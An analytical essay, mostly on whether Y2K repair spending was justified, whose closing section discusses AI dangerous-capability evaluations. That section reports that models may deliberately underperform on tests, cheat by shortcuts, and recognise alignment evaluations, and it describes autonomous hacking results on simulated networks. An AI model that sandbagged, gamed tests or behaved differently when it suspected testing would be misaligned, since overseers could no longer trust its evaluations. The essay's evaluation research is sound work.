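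The market research firm IDC estimated that Italians spent 2.5 billion dollars on the repairs in 1999 alone, a figure Thomas quotes from the Cooperation Center. Critics of the repairs often say that Italy spent little or nothing, but Quiggin himself says only that it limited its work to critical systems. If IDC and Quiggin are both right, Italy is good evidence for repairing the important systems and leaving the rest, but it offers little evidence of what happens to a country that repairs nothing.

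To compare countries of different sizes, the Center needed to know how many computer systems each had. No reliable count existed, so it used telephone lines instead:

| Country | Spending in 1999 | Telephone lines in 1997 | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

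Italy's 2.5 billion dollars, spread over 26 million lines, is about 96 dollars per line. The published figure of 97 dollars presumably comes from less rounded numbers. The United States spent nearly 14 times as much as Italy in total but only twice as much per line. The Center concluded that the real differences between countries were much smaller than they looked.

The measure covers only one year, which is a serious weakness because Americans had started long before. The Senate committee cites IDC's estimate that Americans spent $134 billion in total, or about $780 per line. If the Italians started so late that nearly all their spending fell in 1999, Americans spent about eight times as much per line, rather than twice as much.

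The number of telephone lines is also a poor proxy for the number of computers, since it includes lines in households without a computer and leaves out bank mainframes. Spending is hard to compare between countries too, because a dollar bought more of a programmer's time in Venezuela than in the United States. The Center found that countries more dependent on computers spent more per line, and took that dependence as a reason for the differences. But the index measures what countries spent rather than what they needed to spend, so the same pattern would appear if every country had spent three times too much.

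Even if we accept the index, it gives the Center little support. Across 50 countries, it ranges from $318 per line in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Cheap labour, simple systems and a late start could explain much of that gap, but probably not all of it. Bulgaria is therefore a better example for Quiggin than Italy, although he does not use it.

### Corrections that reached those who did nothing

Defenders of the repairs reply that the outcomes were not independent. The Conversation says that suppliers sent corrections worldwide, so those who prepared protected everyone else, but it offers no data. According to Thomas, early starters got suppliers to correct software and equipment that other customers also used. In *Y2K*, an article written 25 years after the rollover, Quiggin calls this reply "some form of herd immunity".

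Suppose that a hundred firms use the same accounting program, and that its date fault would cost each of them 10,000 pounds. Ten firms complain. The supplier spends 50,000 pounds on a correction and sends it to all hundred, and none has a failure. A comparison of the ten firms with the other 90 would show no benefit from complaining, although the complaints saved the hundred firms a million pounds in total. But one complaint would have been enough, so if the other nine firms that complained each paid a consultant to examine the program, they wasted their money. The savings that such a comparison misses can justify the supplier's correction, but not hundreds of customers checking the same product.

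Some evidence suggests that corrections were widely available. Koskinen told USINFO that many technology companies had given them away, and at Cambridge they arrived in time for all the major equipment that needed them. But Cambridge had asked its suppliers, whereas a firm that did nothing would have received a correction only if it happened to buy a newer version or a new machine, or if the supplier's engineer installed one during ordinary maintenance. This must have happened often, although nobody seems to have counted. But one South Korean video shop had not installed its upgrade, and its computer calculated a late fee of about 7,000 dollars for a tape it recorded as a century overdue.

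The reply works well for small firms, which mostly used standard products, and for bought equipment such as hospital scanners. It does not work for programs that banks and governments had written for themselves, because no outside supplier could correct them. It works little better for bought packages that their owners had heavily modified, as Anderson's former bank had done.

Quiggin asks why, if Italy could rely on other people's work, Australia did not do the same. The question is reasonable for one fairly small country, since suppliers would have corrected their products for American customers anyway. But relying on others would not have worked for everybody. Koskinen thought that if all the large institutions had waited until early 1999, they would never have finished.

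### Cheaper tools and shared test results

Late starters also had less work to do. The Cooperation Center says the cost of repairing a line of code fell to a few pennies, but there is little evidence for this, and the figure probably leaves out testing. More plausibly, late starters saved time because others had already found out which equipment was safe.

Koskinen's favourite example was lifts. Two or three years before the rollover, engineers assumed that lifts were at risk. After about a year of testing, they found that lifts did not have the problem, so anyone who started later could ignore them. In mid-1999 the American chemical manufacturers' association and the Environmental Protection Agency published a brochure listing the systems at risk in a chemical plant and how to repair them. The Center says that serious risks turned out to exist in only a few situations.

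This applies mainly to power stations, telephone networks and factories, including their critical systems. It explains how a country could prepare cheaply, but not why 1.5 million small firms that did nothing to prepare were fine.

Quiggin objects that if engineers really had to check vast numbers of individual devices, as the official account held, late starters could not have copied the results. The objection is partly right. Cautious engineers had a reason to check every device, since seemingly identical ones could differ, but late starters must have skipped most of this checking, and they came to no great harm. The early tests were therefore worth paying for, because everyone learned from them where to look. By 1999 there was much less reason to keep checking kinds of equipment that others had already found safe.

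### Countries with simpler systems

Koskinen also argued that much of the world had little to repair. In most developing countries the power and telephone systems were analogue, with gauges instead of digital displays, and had no major Y2K risk. He worried mostly about financial transactions there, and central banks were already working together on those.

He may well be right about poor countries, but he was describing them in general and gave no figures. The Senate committee admitted that outsiders knew little about how far other countries had automated their power and telephone systems. Before the rollover, some outsiders also worried about Russian natural gas supplies. Finland's gas company, which bought all its gas from Russia, dismissed the concern, and the gas kept flowing. We can't tell from this whether the Russians had repaired their controls or had never needed to.

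Quiggin accepts that very poor countries with few computers had little to fear, but he calls the same explanation "absurd" for Italy. He adds that, among countries that used computers widely, the least advanced should have suffered most, because they relied on mainframes and programs from the 1970s and 1980s. Old programs were more likely to contain the fault, but a failure does less harm where computers exchange little data and clerks still know how to do the work on paper. Simpler systems may therefore explain why Bulgaria and perhaps parts of Russia had little trouble, but they cannot explain why the same was true of Italy, South Korea and American schools.

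### Late work and clocks set back

Some of the supposedly unprepared countries had done more than was apparent. The Senate committee thought it might have underestimated how much they repaired in the last two months of 1999. Multinational companies had also repaired their foreign plants and influenced the countries around them. Many organisations set their clocks back, while others switched to manual working or kept extra staff on duty. The Center adds that public reports on readiness were usually weeks or months out of date.

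The same applies to the American schools. The 28 per cent figure included only schools that had finished their repairs four months before the deadline. Many of the others had probably begun, like the federal agencies classed as unready in 1998.

Quiggin disputes that there was a late effort, at least in Eastern Europe. He writes that the countries from which Western governments had planned to evacuate diplomats did little or nothing more in the second half of 1999. The Western governments, he says, still quietly dropped some of these plans. Neither he nor the committee gives figures, so it is hard to tell which account is right.

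If the committee is right, its reply accounts for critical systems, which most late starters dealt with first. But it also supports the case against the spending. If a few months of hurried repairs, some altered clocks and a night shift kept essential services running in Italy, other countries could perhaps have managed with less too.

Koskinen accepted this for smaller organisations, many of which had made ad hoc repairs at the end and come through well. He denied that large ones could have done the same. The big banks had worked for years on millions of lines of code. Los Angeles County checked thousands of its systems and estimated that about 60 per cent would have stopped, though it was judging its own work.

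Koskinen's guess about the wider consequences was less convincing. He said the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January if everyone had stopped making repairs two years before the rollover. The Exchange had finished its own repairs by then, so he must have been thinking of the banks and brokers it depended on.

### Failures that went unreported

Unprepared countries and firms may have suffered more and kept quiet about it, as Senator Bennett believed, but they could have hidden only the smaller failures.

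Small firms could have had many Y2K faults. The 40 calls to the Small Business Administration are poor evidence of the number, because a shopkeeper whose till stops working will probably ring the supplier rather than a government agency. The President's Council admitted that it could not tell how many of the country's more than 23 million small businesses had had trouble. Even so, if only one in a hundred of the 1.5 million firms that did nothing had been crippled, 15,000 businesses would have been in difficulty in the same week, and journalists looking hard for such stories would probably have found some. Small firms probably had plenty of minor faults and very few disasters, so Quiggin's case for fix on failure is strong for them.

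Counts of failures are not much use for comparing countries, because the best-prepared countries also watched most closely for failures. Thomas's list includes many faults in American air traffic control, some of them in printers, because engineers were on duty and recorded what broke. A country with nobody watching would have missed faults like these.

Reports of Y2K problems at nuclear plants vary widely. Nextgov's *Y2K global glitch list complete* (2000) describes "hiccups" at two reactors in Spain, which had spent less per person than the United States. The Senate committee mentions problems at a foreign nuclear plant, none of which affected safety. Thomas lists 15 reactor shutdowns in four countries, citing a news page that has since disappeared. Fifteen shutdowns would have been among the biggest stories of the night, so the milder accounts are more likely to be right.

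### Where Quiggin and Thomas still disagree

In his article 25 years on, Quiggin finds that hardly anyone has changed their mind. He complains that researchers produced almost no peer-reviewed work on how serious the problem was or what the alternatives would have cost. He also says that the American report concluded that fix on failure was right for small businesses, but the passage he quoted from it in 2004 said only that firms could repair most Y2K failures without inconveniencing people.

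He has always made an exception for critical systems, and in the comments below the article he agrees that in large organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates "the remediation effort was a success". The effort elsewhere annoyed him. He had sat on the board of a government body that mostly produced reports and had no systems that depended on dates, yet the recommended programme even included checking the microwave ovens.

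Thomas concedes that people exaggerated the threat "to some extent", some because they had equipment or advice to sell and others because they thought it was the only way to get attention. He also says that systems turned out to be less dependent on one another than people had feared. This is a large concession, since the most frightening forecasts assumed that failures would spread from one organisation to the next. But he insists that engineers corrected a huge number of real faults, and that this work rescued the late starters.

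The two men therefore agree about a bank's main accounts and would probably agree about a microwave oven. They differ over ordinary business software, which falls between the two in importance. One commenter on Quiggin's article cited capital gains tax, where wrong dates would have led to expensive corrections and lawsuits. Quiggin answered that such calculations go wrong all the time and people mostly correct them afterwards. Earlier in the discussion, another commenter, who had worked on software for medical laboratories, had pointed out that some work cannot be delayed, because blood samples spoil, and that urgent tests would have piled up if all the instruments had failed at once.

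The comparisons cannot settle this because none of them includes a large bank, tax office or medical laboratory known to have left its programs unrepaired.

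## Studies of what the repairs cost and returned

Even a repair that prevents a failure is a waste if it costs more than the failure would have. To judge the Y2K spending, people therefore need to know how much it came to, and the published totals for the world range from about 250 billion dollars to 2 trillion. Taunton (2002), in *Y2K Serendipity*, a doctoral dissertation, cites both extremes. The main estimates are these:

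| Source of estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner | World, forecast | $300–600 billion |
| IDC | World, 1995–2001 | $297–308 billion |
| IDC | United States | $115–134 billion |
| U.S. Department of Commerce | United States, 1995–2001 | About $100 billion |
| OMB | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| Australian government | Australia | A$12 billion |

### Why the totals differ

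The highest figures are forecasts. Besides Gartner's, some were for 400 to 600 billion dollars. Young (2000), in *Reflection on Y2K*, recalls published prices from 50 cents to 3 dollars per line of code, so two forecasters who agreed on the number of lines could still differ sixfold on the cost. The forecast of 1 to 2 trillion dollars also included contingency planning, failed businesses and a wave of lawsuits that never came.

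IDC's estimates changed less. Tech Monitor reports an estimate of 297 billion dollars, or 2.9 per cent of computing budgets from 1995 to 2001, and IDC's later total was 308 billion. Its American figure rose from 115 billion in early 1997 (ESJ's *Sooner or Later, It Adds up to Real Money* (1998)) to 122 billion in February 1999 (ESJ's *The Y2K Drain* (1999)) and then 134 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce used conservative methods and estimated about 100 billion. Nobody had good records. Young, who managed Y2K projects, found that companies that budgeted by department could hardly tell what a firm-wide project had cost.

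Quiggin thinks the Australian total of A$12 billion is too high, because the national government spent only A$544 million even though it checked its systems more systematically than most organisations. The total is 22 times what the national government spent. In the United States, the national total was 12 times the federal government's spending by the Commerce estimate and 16 times by IDC's, and the same ratios would put Australia's total at only A$6.5 to 8.7 billion. But A$12 billion was roughly US$400 per Australian, close to the Commerce estimate of US$365 per American. The official Australian figure could therefore be about right or nearly double the true amount.

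### Upgrades charged to the date fault

All the larger totals include equipment that organisations would have bought sooner or later. Taunton cites reports that companies used Y2K as an excuse to replace routers, mainframes and PCs. *Managing ICT Risk*, a chapter of the National Research Council's study of the US Air Force, reports that one unit replaced generators dating from 1948. The cost of repairs is hard to separate from the cost of such purchases, because one change often forced another. New e-mail software, for instance, could make the existing hardware obsolete.

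An upgrade that Y2K only brought forward should not count in full as a Y2K cost. Suppose a firm pays $100,000 in 1998 for a computer it would otherwise have bought in 2000. Its accounts may charge the whole sum to Y2K, but at 8 per cent interest the date fault has cost it only about $17,000, which is two years' interest.

The totals also leave out the work that people gave up to make the repairs. IDC said its figure would have been higher if companies had not dropped other projects to pay for them. According to cabinet papers reported by SBS, Australia's immigration minister, Philip Ruddock, complained that Y2K had "savagely reduced" his department's budget. One Air Force manager thought the real loss was the new functions his staff had no time to build.

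### The estimate of 41 billion dollars wasted

The claim that Americans wasted about 40 billion dollars comes from an estimate that IDC published in January 2000. Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?* gives the breakdown:

| Overspending, in billions of dollars | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| Extra staff over the new year | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| Contingency planning | 8.6 | 19.9 |
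| Repairs | 20–30 | 40–50 |
| Total | 31–41 | 66–76 |

The staff costs are the easiest to estimate, but whether they were waste is debatable. The Pentagon recovered its satellite data within hours because it had specialists on duty that night. The repairs are the largest part of the total and the least certain. *Execs back Y2K spending all the way* (Hoffman and King, 2000) reports that IDC estimated the overspending by comparing American spending and results with those of other countries. IDC had surveyed 10,000 organisations in 17 countries and asked analysts about the effects of Y2K in more than 40 countries.

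Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K Readiness Commission, objected that IDC had relied on countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended much less on computers (Barton, in *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers*). Logan had his own commission to defend, but his objection is good and applies to most comparisons of countries. IDC was not neutral either, because it had been telling clients for two years that Y2K would not be catastrophic, and a large estimate of waste supported that advice.

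Leon Kappelman, a Y2K specialist at the University of North Texas, replied that about a quarter of all computing projects deliver nothing. He argued that a quarter of the Y2K spending would be 71 billion dollars, so wasting 41 billion was better than normal. But he was comparing American waste with worldwide spending. A quarter of the 134 billion Americans spent is 33.5 billion, which falls within IDC's range. On these figures, Y2K work was about as wasteful as other computing work, and Americans spent at least two-thirds of the money usefully. This gives little support to Quiggin's view that most of it was wasted. Taunton cites Koskinen's estimate that at most 10 billion was wasted.

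### What treasuries expected

Some government economists had predicted that little would go wrong. In March 1999 Australia's foreign affairs department warned the cabinet that up to half of the world's governments and companies might have a critical failure, and that the total cost could reach 3.2 trillion dollars. The Treasury called this "overly pessimistic", according to The Canberra Times. It thought the economic effect would probably be small and was puzzled that the department rated Japan and Germany as high risks. The Treasury argued that firms knew exactly when the trouble would come, so they could plan other ways to keep producing until they had fixed it. It was more worried that businesses and consumers would lose confidence.

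The Treasury predicted the outcome correctly, but it assumed that repairs would be made. Most large organisations were already well into their repair programmes when it made the prediction, and its argument relied on firms using the warning to prepare.

National output is also a poor measure of this kind of harm. New Zealand's Treasury noted that a power crisis in Auckland had caused a lot of disruption with little or no effect on the country's output, because people found other ways to work and the repairs created business. It estimated that Y2K spending had added 0.1 to 0.3 per cent to growth in 1997, 1998 and 1999, as Brian Fallow reported. The U.S. Department of Commerce expected any lost production to be made up, as it had been after the 1998 strike at General Motors. Spending on a useless repair still raises measured output, which hardly reflects harm such as the wrong results that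 the Sheffield hospital gave to pregnant women.

### Spending and the market value of firms

Mark Anderson, Rajiv Banker and Sury Ravindran looked at what investors thought of the spending. Their *Value Implications of Investments in Information Technology* (2006) covers the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies. Since 1998 the SEC had required listed companies to publish their Y2K costs, including new systems that they bought or brought forward because of the date. The basic model is:

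market value = *a* + *b*₁ × book value + *b*₂ × earnings + *b*₃ × Y2K spending

Book value is a company's worth in its own accounts. The number *b*₃ is how much more investors paid for a company for each extra dollar it spent on Y2K, when book value and earnings were the same. In an earlier analysis of 476 companies, the three researchers found that *b*₃ was about 62 dollars in March 1999 and 27 a year later. In the 2006 paper, they again found that market value rose with spending, especially in industries that computers were transforming. In those industries, companies that spent more also had higher earnings afterwards.

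The spending itself is unlikely to have returned 62 dollars for each dollar, because a company that spent 25 million dollars would then have gained 1.55 billion in market value. More probably, companies that investors already admired also spent more on computers. The researchers tried to allow for this, for instance by adding research spending and growth to the model, but they could not include everything investors knew about a company.

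They also did not expect corrected dates to add value, and attributed the gain to new systems that connected a company's departments to each other and to its suppliers. If they are right, Y2K pushed some large companies into upgrades that were good investments. That would not show whether searching old programs for dates was worthwhile.

### The Federal Reserve's options

The US Federal Reserve prepared for a shortage of cash. Banks did not want to make loans that fell due around the new year, because the borrower's computers might fail. On 29 September 1999, when three-month loans first reached the new year, the gap between their interest rate and the rate on one-month loans jumped from 0.13 to 0.68 percentage points.

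*Y2K Options and the Liquidity Premium in Treasury Bond Markets* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2006) describes options that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York sold to bond dealers in seven auctions between 20 October and 1 December 1999. Each option gave a dealer the right to borrow 50 million dollars overnight, during a set week around the new year, at 1.5 percentage points above the Fed's target rate. Dealers had not needed to pay that much at any year-end since 1991, so they would use the options only in an unusually bad shortage of cash. The price of options for the rollover week peaked at 0.16 percentage points on 3 November and had fallen to 0.02 by the last auction.

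Sundaresan and Wang tested whether the options had calmed the market by studying the gap in yield between the newest US Treasury notes and slightly older ones. The two are almost the same investment, but the newest notes are easier to sell, and investors pay more for that when they fear a shortage of cash. A model using the auction calendar, the supply of notes and the cost of commercial borrowing explained 37 per cent of the daily variation in the gap from January 1999 to January 2000. Adding a measure based on the options' prices raised this to 66 per cent. The gap narrowed as the options became cheaper, and Sundaresan and Wang concluded that the Fed had helped to ease dealers' fears. They drew the same conclusion in the published version, *Y2K Options and the Liquidity Premium in Treasury Markets* (2009).

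This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only seven auctions. Sundaresan and Wang had to fill in the values for the days between auctions and assume a constant value before the first. Reassuring news about Y2K in the same weeks could have reduced both the price of the options and the gap. The benefit was limited to the Treasury market. Over December, the extra interest that non-financial companies paid on short-term loans rose from 0.32 percentage points to a peak of 1.16. Sundaresan and Wang also did not calculate the programme's cost.

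However, the options depended on a known date. The Fed had to promise the money for only three particular weeks, but it would have had to keep the offer open indefinitely to guard against an undated hazard.

### Inventories and continuity plans

Defenders of the spending also point to its lasting benefits. Young lists better documentation, better testing and, for many organisations, the first complete inventory of their hardware and software. General Motors spent about 760 million dollars on Y2K, and one of its directors, Don Costantino, called the inventories "an absolute gold mine" for reducing costs.

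Taunton tried to measure such benefits with a questionnaire sent to 250 large organisations. He found no statistically significant relationship between the effort and money they had put into Y2K and the unexpected benefits they reported. Organisations may still have benefited, since an inventory can be useful whatever it cost.

Some people also claim that Y2K continuity plans helped organisations cope with the attacks of 11 September 2001. This is plausible, because a plan for working without telephones or electricity is useful whatever caused the outage. But the evidence seems to be mostly anecdotal. Quiggin looked at 160 news stories from October 2003 that mentioned Y2K. Some described the preparations as practice for emergencies like the attacks, while more than 100 treated Y2K as an unfounded scare or as a boom in equipment sales. Measuring the benefit would have required comparing organisations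 that had such plans with similar ones that did not.

The Air Force's experience is better documented and less encouraging. Before Y2K its units rarely reviewed their continuity plans, and some could not find them. Y2K managers improved the plans and built a central inventory of systems. Yet the Air Force made little formal effort to use either in its later work on computer security. That work dealt with hostile attackers, whereas the date fault had come from the systems themselves. Commanders had learned to treat Y2K as a problem for the whole organisation, but they handed the protection of critical infrastructure back to the computing staff. One unit warned that the inventory would soon be out of date without money to maintain it. The inventory also needed guarding, because an enemy could have used it as a list of targets.

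### A break-even calculation

None of these studies estimates how likely a serious failure was without repairs, so they cannot show whether the spending was worthwhile. But a simple calculation shows how large the danger had to be to justify it. The amounts below are illustrative, except for IDC's total.

Let *C* be the cost of remediation, *U* the value of the upgrades included in it, and *F* what people would have spent on repairs under fix on failure. Let *L* be the size of a serious loss and *p* the amount by which remediation reduces its probability. Remediation pays if

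*p* × *L* > *C* − *U* − *F*

IDC puts *C* at 134 billion dollars for the United States. If *U* is 34 billion and *F* is 20 billion, the repairs had to save at least 80 billion.

| Reduction in probability | Loss needed to break even | Share of US output in 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $8 trillion | 83% |
| 5 percentage points | $1.6 trillion | 17% |
| 10 percentage points | $800 billion | 8% |
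| 50 percentage points | $160 billion | 2% |

A small chance of disaster therefore does not justify the spending unless the disaster would have destroyed a large part of a year's output. The spending is easier to justify by the ordinary failures that would almost certainly have happened without it. If wrong bills, delays and lost work had cost each American about 300 dollars, the total would have been about 80 billion dollars.

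The Australian foreign affairs department's figure of 3.2 trillion can serve as the worldwide loss, if it was in US dollars. The 308 billion that IDC gives for spending on repairs, with no deductions, would then break even if the repairs reduced the probability of that loss by about 10 percentage points.

A programme can also save more than it costs overall and still include a lot of waste. Suppose the first 40 billion of the 80 billion dollars went on critical systems and cut the chance of a 2-trillion-dollar loss from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, saving 180 billion on average. If the other 40 billion went on everything else and cut the chance from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, it would save only 10 billion on average. The whole programme would save 190 billion dollars at a cost of 80 billion, but its managers should have stopped after the critical systems, because the rest of the work cost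 30 billion more than it saved.

### Why managers did not stop

In Quiggin's explanation, managers had much more to fear from doing too little than from spending too much. A manager who argued for fixing systems only when they failed would get little credit for being right, and would take the blame for any failure, whether or not Y2K caused it. Repairing everything was safe, because a quiet new year would look like success.

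If repairs costing 1 million dollars would remove a 1 per cent chance of a 10-million-dollar failure, the firm should not make them, because the expected loss is only 100,000 dollars. The manager may well make them anyway, since the firm pays for the repairs but the manager would be blamed for a failure.

The fear of lawsuits made this worse, especially because jurors could easily understand the fault. Quiggin gives less weight to lobbying by consultants, who he thinks took advantage of an existing fear.

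The Air Force's computing staff dealt with software faults every day, but its senior officers saw a failure as a threat to their careers and would accept no risk. People who certified systems feared having to testify in court. One manager spent a week recertifying a system after a minor change because he could not rule out a failure. Another unit spent months on an inventory that included checking whether a Toyota Land Cruiser was ready for 2000.

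Managers faced some blame for waste. Computerworld describes one who called his consultant in a panic days after the rollover because he expected his fellow executives to ask whether the spending had been overkill. He persuaded them that it had been worthwhile.

Organisations that did too little are a harder test of the theory. Small firms fit it, because an owner pays for both the repairs and the failures and so has no reason to overspend. About 1.5 million American small firms did nothing. Schools and hospitals fit less well, because their managers could also expect public blame, yet the U.S. Department of Commerce named education and health care among the least prepared sectors. These organisations may have lacked the money. The department expected regulated firms and government agencies to try to fix everything, partly because they could pass on the cost, and expected firms in competitive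 markets to accept some risk.

Many large companies also started late. Young guesses that more than half began at least a year later than they should have, often because the work brought in no revenue. Some took it seriously only when their directors learned that they could be personally liable. At the British bank where Ross Anderson worked in the 1980s, the security manager who gave the warning suffered for it, while the executives who overruled him had 13 years to leave their posts before anything failed.

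Fear of blame explains the excesses of 1998 and 1999 better than the neglect of earlier years, because it motivates managers who expect to still be in their jobs when the failure comes. By 1998 nearly all managers could expect this, because the date was known and close. With an undated hazard, managers may expect to have left before the failure comes, so the same concern for their careers could lead them to do too little.

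Quiggin suggested officially appointing someone to argue the sceptical case, as the Catholic Church's devil's advocate once argued against proposed saints. Australia's Treasury did something like this in 1999, but by then much of the money had been spent. One Air Force command set up a board to question whether programs needed certifying, but its senior officers still insisted on zero risk. Quiggin doubted that such measures would have prevented the overspending, but he thought they might have reduced it and moved some of the money from date repairs to general disaster preparation.

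## What tests of AI models reveal about when a danger arrives

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what an AI model can do under certain conditions. That is only part of what determines when harm will come, so nobody can work out a date from the results in the way that managers, by 1998, could work out when the Y2K fault would reach each of their programs.

### What an evaluation measures

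Much of the public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. Its most detailed figures are about hacking. AISI sets models tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website, and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It calculates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model would complete 80 per cent of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, at 16 minutes.

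To test models on longer attacks, AISI uses a cyber range, a simulated company network. An attack on its range "The Last Ones" takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that an expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

Developers compare results like these with thresholds they have set in advance. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking specifies abilities but no date. A model meets it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

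### From a test result to a date

For Y2K the date came from simple arithmetic, and a clock-forward test could show the failure itself in advance. For an AI model, the sum has more terms:

date of harm = *A* + *D* + *U*

Here *A* is the date some model first has the ability, *D* is the time from then until someone willing to misuse the ability can obtain it, and *U* is the further time until they use it successfully. An evaluation gives evidence only about *A*. If a model passes, *A* is in the past, provided the ability also works outside the test. If every model fails, *A* is still to come, provided the test drew out everything the models could do. *D* depends mostly on what developers release, and *U* mostly on what attackers want and what defenders have done by then.

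Y2K programmers could set a computer's clock forward to see what would fail in 2000, but nobody can test an AI model that does not exist yet. The best substitute is to test each new model and extend the trend in the results.

### How fast the measured ability has grown

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, a rate the UK government published in December. By February 2026 AISI had revised its estimate to 4.7 months. Results for software engineering from METR, a research non-profit, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. Then two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did far better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

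These rates would have produced poor forecasts. A time horizon has to double about 4.9 times to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours. Starting from Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, that would take 39 months at the slower rate, until around the end of 2028, and 23 months at the faster rate, until August 2027. But by the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's longest tasks, of about eight hours or more, on every attempt. The comparison is a little unfair, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its time and six tasks are a small sample, but even the faster forecast was more than a year too late.

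AISI had checked how much its estimate of 4.7 months depended on any one model. Leaving out models one at a time gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would move the forecast date by only about four months. But the check covered only past models, and the next ones did not follow the curve.

Mythos Preview was also near the limit of what these tasks could measure, so AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Earlier ranges had a weakness planted for the model to find, and this one had none. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave the results for three OpenAI models. Constantin adds the times and costs:

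| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", and Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised the institute. Nobody could have read a trend from the test in time because, as the table shows, one model always failed it and the next always passed, with no partial scores in between.

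Scores have risen just as abruptly outside hacking. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent on the standard one.

### Whether the test drew out the full ability

In its time-horizon tests, AISI limits elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to do its best. It allows each model 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a short piece of text that the model reads or writes). Without this cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. On its ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks the models would still improve with more. The published horizons therefore compare models fairly with one another but understate what an attacker using more tokens could get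 from them.

A model can also change without a change of name. After AISI published its first results on Mythos Preview, it received a newer version. That version completed one range, The Last Ones, in six of ten attempts and another, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. The first results were therefore out of date as a measure of the model's limit before the next model appeared.

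A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 AISI published a study of ten methods for detecting it. The researchers had trained the models to underperform, so the results may not apply to a model that underperforms without such training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on one of its models, has a section on deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

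Cheating, by contrast, makes tests overstate a model's skill, because the model finds the answer by a shortcut. AISI built a monitor to count attempts at cheating, but treats its counts as a minimum because the monitor may miss some.

### What test awareness implies

A model can hold back for a test only if it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, rather than what it can do.

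The figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because a model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's narrower measure uses readings of the model's internal activity. These readings connected test awareness to something the model chose to do in 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without such an estimate, it is hard to know how far to discount a good test result.

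If a model behaves well in an alignment test while it suspects it is being tested, its developers learn little about how it will behave when it doesn't.

Capability tests are less affected when a model suspects it is being tested. A model can't break into a network just by suspecting that the network is simulated, so a success is still good evidence of ability unless the model cheated. A failure is weaker evidence, because a model that suspected a test could have failed deliberately. AISI's 96 per cent figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 ever did this, and because it comes from an alignment test, it does not show how often the model suspects a test during a hacking task. But it does mean that a failed capability test is not proof that the danger is still some way off.

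### Whether the ability works outside the test

Most of the errors so far make a model look weaker than it is, but an artificial setting can make it look stronger. The Last Ones starts with the attacker already inside a network that nobody is defending. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the ranges AISI was using in July 2026 also had no penalty for setting off an alarm.

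Zero Energy has stronger security and follows many recommended practices. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching Zero Energy, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards against misuse.

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately and reported the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model succeeded every time in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws. On evasion, which matters most when a target is monitored, it scored 52 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

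OpenAI nevertheless rates the model Critical, and AISI thinks its own results support that rating. The two findings may be compatible, since "hardened" can mean a network that follows good practice or one with every defence in place and people on duty. Many real organisations have neither kind of network, and the ability probably already works against them. The tests don't establish whether it would work against a well-run bank.

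Old test material can inflate a score too. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Models may do better on older flaws partly because people have written about them, though the newer flaws could also be harder. Either way, an attacker who wants to exploit a flaw before anyone repairs it needs the ability that the rebuilt test measures.

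### Who can obtain the ability

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but these controls are imperfect. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

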